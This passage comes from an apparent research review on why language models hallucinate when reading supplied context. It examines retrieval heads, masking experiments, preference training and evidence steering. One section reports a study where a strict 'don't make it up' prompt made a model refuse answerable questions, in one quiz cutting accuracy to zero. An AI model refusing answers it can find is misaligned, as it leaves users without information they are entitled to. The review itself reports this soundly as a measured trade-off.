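Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for it, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket starts at zero and grows if the intact model's answer becomes more likely or the masked copy's answer becomes less likely. No stronger model supplies the good answers, which removes one of the difficulties in interpreting RHIO.

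The requests sent to Llama-3.1-8B average only 64 tokens, but the copy with masked retrieval heads still fails to use information in its context. When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, it shortened the name to "Chengdu" and left out part of the street address. In other cases it did not follow the required format or contradicted its own reasoning. A copy with other heads masked wrote the company's name and address correctly.

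Ma and Okazaki tested the trained models on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's scores on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The last two columns differ only in which 40 heads were masked to create the rejected answers.

| Task | Before training | Retrieval heads masked | Other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages by relevance | 13.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| Writing answers with citations | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
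| Questions about long documents | 42.7 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| Questions about retrieved passages | 58.6 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.8 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Finding planted facts | 95.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| Summaries | 27.8 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| Average | 46.4 | 48.7 | 47.2 |

The control, which masked other heads, produced about a third of the average gain. The largest improvement, in summaries, was not specific to retrieval heads, since the control did slightly better. Nearly two-thirds of RetMask's average advantage over the control came from ranking passages. The citation score rose by 70%, but it started so low that the model still did the task badly.

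The advantage in ranking and citation seems to be real, because it appeared again when the researchers repeated the training with a different collection of user requests. The ranking score was 19.3 for retrieval heads and 12.9 for other heads, and the citation scores were 6.1 and 4.1. Both tasks require the model to keep track of which passage contained what. By contrast, training Llama to prefer good answers in general lowered the average to 46.1. For that training, another model chose the better and worse of the intact Llama's answers.

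The results for other models are weaker. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 44.7 to 45.6 with RetMask and to 45.5 with other heads masked. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.1 difference could easily be chance. For Olmo-3, an early version of the paper reported little benefit and attributed this to the model's retrieval ability being spread over many heads. Ma and Okazaki later found an error in those experiments. After correcting it, they report that RetMask beat the controls at every text length in both versions of Olmo-3 they tested.

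They still argue that RetMask works best when a few heads do most of the retrieval, because masking those heads then does more damage and produces a clearer contrast. This is reasonable, but the evidence comes from only three models, since the fourth model's head scores aren't comparable with the others. The same idea also seemed to explain the mistaken Olmo-3 result.

### What successful training says about natural errors

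Both studies show that a model can learn something useful from the answers it gives when its retrieval heads are masked. They don't show that faulty retrieval heads caused its errors before training, because training changes weights throughout the model and can compensate for a fault somewhere else.

After training with RetMask, the retrieval scores of Llama's 40 masked heads had risen by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads, which seems to link RetMask's gains more closely to the masked heads. But a head earns a retrieval score only when the model writes the correct words, so the scores would also rise if the model found more needles for some other reason. Most of the other heads rarely copy anything, so their scores would rise little in either case. The researchers don't report how the scores changed in the models trained with other heads masked, which would show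 whether the increase was specific to RetMask.

RHIO was also tested on unsupported statements, but without a control for the choice of heads, whereas RetMask has that control but was tested mainly on tasks such as ranking and recall. Testing RetMask's trained models on GroundBench would show whether learning from damage to retrieval heads reduces contextual hallucinations more than learning from damage to other heads.

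## Do these heads explain the errors of an undamaged model?

Failing retrieval heads probably explain some of an undamaged model's errors, but in many cases the model seems to attend to the right passage and still gets the answer wrong. Masking experiments show that lookup depends on these heads, but they don't measure how common each case is. Only a few researchers have examined undamaged models as they make errors.

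### Where the heads attend when a model invents

Wu and colleagues examined cases where intact models failed the needle test. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, the usual attention sink. When it copied something irrelevant from the surrounding text, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

In the second kind of failure, the heads copied as usual, but from the wrong passage. Only the first kind resembles what happens when researchers mask the heads.

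Wu and colleagues give no counts for either pattern, so we don't know how common they are. We would also expect a retrieval head to attend to the first token when it has nothing to copy. Lin and colleagues' counts showed that most of the heads that copy are idle at any given step, even while the model is answering correctly. A better test would compare the heads just before the first wrong word with the same heads at the same point in a correct answer. Once the model has begun to recommend the beach, the needle may contain nothing for the heads to match, and we can no longer tell from their attention why the model started that way.

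Models that describe images show a similar pattern. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) took the 300 heads that attend most to the image and measured how much of that attention went to its uninformative parts. The share was consistently higher when the model named something that wasn't in the image. This is also a correlation, but the paper at least compares hallucinated words with correct ones.

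### Do masked models make the same mistakes?

If failing retrieval heads cause natural errors, masking those heads should cause similar ones. Huang and colleagues tested this before they developed RHIO, the training method that uses a masked model's answers as bad examples. They used CLAPNQ, a set of 300 real search questions that call for paragraph-length answers. Each question comes with one document that contains the answer and four others from Wikipedia. The table gives the average share of an answer's sentences that a checking model judged supported.

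| Model | Intact | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 80.1% | 35.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 80.1% | 41.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 86.4% | 51.5% | 88.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is large for all three model sizes, so these heads matter for long answers as well as for needle tests. But this result comes from masking heads, and it doesn't show why the intact 7B model left about a fifth of its sentences unsupported.

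To find out, Huang and colleagues took 50 unfaithful answers from the intact 7B model and sorted them by hand into three types:

- Fabricated: the model makes up facts that don't come from the documents.
- Incomplete: part of the answer is faithful, and the model makes up the rest.
- Inconsistent: the answer contradicts the documents, typically because the model combined them wrongly.

Incomplete answers were the most common type of error, followed by fabricated ones, and the order was the same for the masked model. Huang and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads "potentially" explain faithfulness in long answers.

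This is weak support for a shared cause. With 50 answers, a type that makes up half the sample could plausibly make up anything from 36% to 64% of all such errors, so two quite different sets of errors could look alike. The types are also very broad. For example, a model could produce a half-faithful, half-invented answer because its memory overrides a document it has read properly. The comparison didn't include a model with 100 other heads masked, which would have shown whether the resemblance is specific to retrieval heads.

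Masking causes some mistakes that don't fit the three types, such as the ignored formats and contradictory reasoning that Ma and Okazaki saw. But their requests were ordinary chat messages, so the difference may come from the task.

### Finding the passage and still getting it wrong

The main evidence that these errors are not simply failures to attend to the right passage comes from the audit described earlier. Sun and colleagues found that in 77.5% of hallucinated cases, the most attended passage could be used to detect the error. They conclude that the model usually attends to the right information but then fails to retain it.

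To find that passage, Sun and colleagues averaged the attention scores while the model wrote the unsupported words. They then asked GPT-4o to answer yes or no to whether the passage could "support the existence of a conflict in the response". Besides the problems already described, this question is hard to apply to some errors. If a model adds a detail the document never mentions, no passage contradicts it, so it's unclear which passage would be the right one. They also don't report how many cases they checked.

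The averaging is a bigger problem for anyone interested in retrieval heads. The average apparently covered all of the model's heads, and only a few per cent of those are retrieval heads. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 heads are retrieval heads and each puts 40% of its attention on the wrong passage, while the other 974 each put 5% on the right one. The average is then about 4.8% for the right passage and 2.0% for the wrong one, so the audit would count the model as attending to the right passage, although none of the retrieval heads did.

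Averaging across heads also caused problems in a study of models that read images. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found that more attention to the image was associated with hallucination in some heads and with correct answers in others. Averaging the heads in each layer made hallucinations harder to detect in every setting tested.

The general idea that a model can attend to evidence without using it has some independent support. *MMLongCite* (2025) tested whether vision-language models cite the right evidence in long inputs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed to attend to the evidence to answer well, but attention alone wasn't enough. When it attended to the evidence but cited it poorly, its accuracy was only 38.9%.

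Sun and colleagues suspect that copy-suppression heads erase information the model has found. This remains a guess, because they did not look for such heads in Llama-2 or try switching them off. The copying heads may instead have attended to the right words but written too weak a signal.

### Strengthening the evidence at the point of error

If an error occurs because the signal from the document is too weak, strengthening that signal should correct it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, tested this on hallucinations from RAGTruth. They first developed a way to measure the influence of one piece of text, using pairs of prompts identical except for that piece. For example, the evidence might support the answer 2024 in one prompt and 2029 in the other, so any difference in the model's predictions must come from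 the evidence.

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so it can be split up by source. Chen and colleagues keep only the terms that come from the evidence $S$ and add them up over all the heads in a layer:

$$B^{l}_i = \sum_h \sum_{s \in S} a^{l,h}_{is}\, x_s W^{l,h}_{OV}$$

This is what the evidence contributes directly to position $i$ through attention in layer $l$. Let $\Delta B^l$ be the difference in this contribution between the two prompts, and let $g_l$ be the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change would most increase the log probability of a particular word. If $\theta_l$ is the angle between the two, the evidence changes the word's log probability by approximately

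$$\delta \approx \sum_l g_l \cdot \Delta B^l = \sum_l \|g_l\|\,\|\Delta B^l\| \cos\theta_l$$

For the evidence to have much influence, some of these terms must be large, and their signs must mostly agree. If three layers contribute 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the total is 2.0 and the word becomes about seven times as likely. If the middle layer contributes −0.7 instead, the total is 0.6 and the word becomes less than twice as likely, even though each contribution is the same size as before.

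In the three models tested (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), $\Delta B^l$ grew in later layers while the gradient shrank, so the evidence had the most influence in the middle-to-late layers. The approximation is fairly good, and for evidence it gave the right direction of the overall effect in 94% to 97% of responses.

Chen and colleagues then took hallucinated responses from RAGTruth, cut them off just before the wrong fact, and had the three models continue. The models gave the supported fact in about 62% of cases. When the researchers removed the evidence's contribution, this fell to between 8% and 14%. The drop shows, as masking does, that a correct answer depends on the evidence. The 62% figure shows that the tested models would not have made many of these errors themselves. RAGTruth's responses come from 2023 models, so Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 were continuing text that another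 model had started.

The more informative test used the cases where the tested model also preferred a wrong token. At that point, Chen and colleagues strengthened the evidence's contribution by a chosen weight. As a control, they used a random vector of the same size.

| Weight | Right token ranked first | Same, random vector | Supported fact stated | Same, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
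| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 41.2% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 6.2% | 43.8% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 5.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| 16 | 32.5% | 2.5% | 61.2% | 25.0% |

A model can state the right fact without choosing the expected token first, because it can word the sentence differently. The percentages are consistent with a total of 80 cases. If that is the total, the models initially stated the wrong fact, or none, in 57 cases, and a weight of 4 reduced that number by 23, or about 40%.

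Whether an error can be reversed depends on how far the right token is behind. Chen and colleagues measure this by the margin, the log probability of the right token minus that of its strongest rival. For the RAGTruth cases, the margin was about −5.4, which makes the rival around 220 times as likely. A weight of 1 raised the margin by 1.1. If the effect stayed proportional, a typical case would need a weight of about 5 for the right token to catch up. When the models broke a rule in the prompt, such as an instruction about format, the margin was about −14.6, and even a weight of 16 never put the right token first.

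This study comes closer than the other studies of text models to showing what causes natural errors. It corrects some real hallucinations by strengthening one specific signal, while an equally large random change does not help. The result also suggests that, in the corrected cases, some attention had already reached the evidence, because otherwise there would have been nothing to strengthen.

But the contribution adds up all the heads in each layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether retrieval heads were responsible for the weak signal. Someone also has to mark the sentence that contains the answer, so the method can be used to study errors but not yet to prevent them. The random vector is also a rather easy control to beat. Strengthening a different passage from the same document would have shown whether the model needed that sentence or just more influence from the source.

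Chen and colleagues also found that errors can start before the wrong fact appears. When they removed the evidence's contribution from faithful answers, the first change in wording came before the fact in 84% to 87% of cases, typically by six to eight tokens. The model's earlier words can evidently carry some of the information forward. An audit that checks attention only while the model writes the wrong words, as Sun and colleagues' did, could miss where the error began.

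### Heads that push towards the error

An error can also come from heads that support the wrong answer. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, the study of text-image conflicts mentioned earlier, found such heads in five models. In a typical case, the user's question assumes the picture contains an object that isn't there, and the model answers as if it were.

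To find the heads, the researchers ran each model on the misleading question and on a neutral question about the same picture. They measured how strongly the model favoured the hallucinated answer $y_h$ over the factual answer $y_f$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln P(y_h) - \ln P(y_f)$$

They then took one head's output from the neutral run and put it into the misleading run. If $\mathcal{L}$ fell, the head had been driving the hallucination, and if it rose, the head had been suppressing it. They averaged the changes over 256 examples, then tested the effect of zeroing the selected heads on 500 new examples. The table shows how often each model followed the false assumption.

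| Model | Hallucination rate, intact | Driving heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% |

Masking the resisting heads had the opposite effect, and masking random heads had almost none. Masking the driving heads also helped with false assumptions about an object's properties or its relation to other objects, although the researchers had selected those heads using only questions about missing objects.

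This result goes further than the Lookback Lens, whose negatively weighted heads only correlate with errors, because removing certain heads from an otherwise intact model prevents some of its mistakes. The driving heads' scores added up to about one and a half times those of the resisting heads, but resistance was concentrated in fewer heads. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27% of all the resistance, compared with 14% for the top five driving heads.

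The driving heads are not necessarily harmful, because in these tests they follow the text of the prompt. If the prompt contained a correct document, the same heads might keep the answer faithful to it. The study didn't check whether they overlap with retrieval heads. Removing them can also lower accuracy. InternVL3's accuracy on neutral questions fell from 73.5% to 68.8% even when a detector switched the heads off only in suspected conflicts.

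### Why a failed lookup leads to invention

None of this explains why a model that fails to find the answer makes one up instead of saying it can't find one. Part of the reason is probably that the attention mechanism has no signal for a failed search, since a head's weights add up to one whether or not the text contains a match. The model still has to produce a next token, and if the document contributes little, the question and the model's training still make a plausible answer likely, such as going to the beach. For the model to refuse instead, training or the prompt has to make a refusal more likely than that answer.

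Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) show how much the prompt can matter in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels, so that models could not answer from memory, and gave 30-question quizzes to four low-cost commercial models from 2025. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer if the text didn't state one. The other prompt also told the models to reply "Not mentioned" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and ended with "Don't make it up".

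Faithfulness here measures whether a model avoids inventing answers that the text doesn't contain. With the stricter prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness score rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, but its accuracy on facts that were in the text fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. At the longest input, about 272,000 tokens, faithfulness rose 17 points, from 73% to 90%, and accuracy fell by the same amount, from 89% to 72%.

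Under the other prompt, it could find many of the facts it now missed. Refusing is therefore partly separate from finding the answer, and a model can get either one wrong. The effect also varies between models. The stricter prompt made little difference to Gemini-2.5-flash or Claude-4.5-haiku, but it raised Deepseek-v3.2's faithfulness by 4.5 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

A model that refuses every question would get a perfect faithfulness score. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". ChatGPT-5-mini came close to it in one quiz where the facts clustered around the middle of the text. The stricter prompt raised its faithfulness from 80% to 100% but cut its accuracy on stated facts from 60% to zero.

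When a model with masked heads recommends the Golden Gate Bridge, the masking explains why it missed the sandwich, but the prompt and the model's training may explain why it didn't say it couldn't find an answer. Li and colleagues' masked vision models did sometimes reply that they lacked information. Running the same mask with both prompts would show how much of the invention the masking causes.

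### Four ways to get the opening time wrong

The evidence points to at least four kinds of failure. The model may fail to attend to the source, attend to the wrong part of it, or lose the information it retrieved, or its memory may outweigh the document. Suppose again that a clinic opens at nine but the model's memory holds ten. Suppose also that the document adds ten points to "nine" when a head gives all of its attention to the right sentence, and that memory normally adds four points to "ten". The last column shows the scores after adding four times the signal the head took from the right sentence.

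| What goes wrong | Attention to the right sentence | "Nine" against "ten" | After strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 6 to 4 | – |
| Not looking | 0.1 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| Looking at another clinic that opens at ten | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| A later head erases three points | 0.6 | 3 to 4 | 27 to 4 |
| Memory adds seven points instead of four | 0.6 | 6 to 7 | 30 to 7 |

Strengthening the evidence corrects three of the four errors, so Chen and colleagues' success doesn't show which of the three had occurred. Measuring attention separates the first two errors from the last two, but it doesn't show whether a later component erased the signal or memory outweighed it.

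Studies that look only at the output have the same limitation. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) found that the model ignored retrieved evidence in 28.4% of cases for medical questions and 42.3% for HotpotQA, while the evidence itself was inadequate in only 7.0% and 5.8%. The output would be the same whether the model favored its memory over the evidence or never attended to the evidence, although the paper's term for these cases, "evidence override", suggests the former.

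There is better evidence that a model's memory can outweigh a document. In the ParamMute experiments, switching off some feed-forward layers made the model answer from memory less often. But the experiments used only questions that the model had already answered wrongly from memory, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

Competition within the prompt also matters. Chen and colleagues gave three models two sources with different answers and marked one source as primary. The models preferred the primary source's answer in only 28% to 35% of cases. Weakening the other source made the primary source's answer more competitive in all three models. The wrong answer came from the prompt, so boosting everything in the prompt might not have helped.

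Some of the disagreement between these studies may reflect the length of the text. Wu and colleagues saw heads fall back on the first token in needle tests, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In the DySCO experiments, attention to the right connection weakened as the list grew. Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used RAGTruth, whose sources are short passages, news articles and business records, so the right sentence is much easier to find. Failed lookup may therefore cause a larger share of the errors in long documents, while lost or outweighed evidence may matter more in short ones.

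None of the four accounts fits the ultrasound answer well. The model copied the right numbers but attached them to the wrong claim, which could happen even if its retrieval heads worked perfectly.
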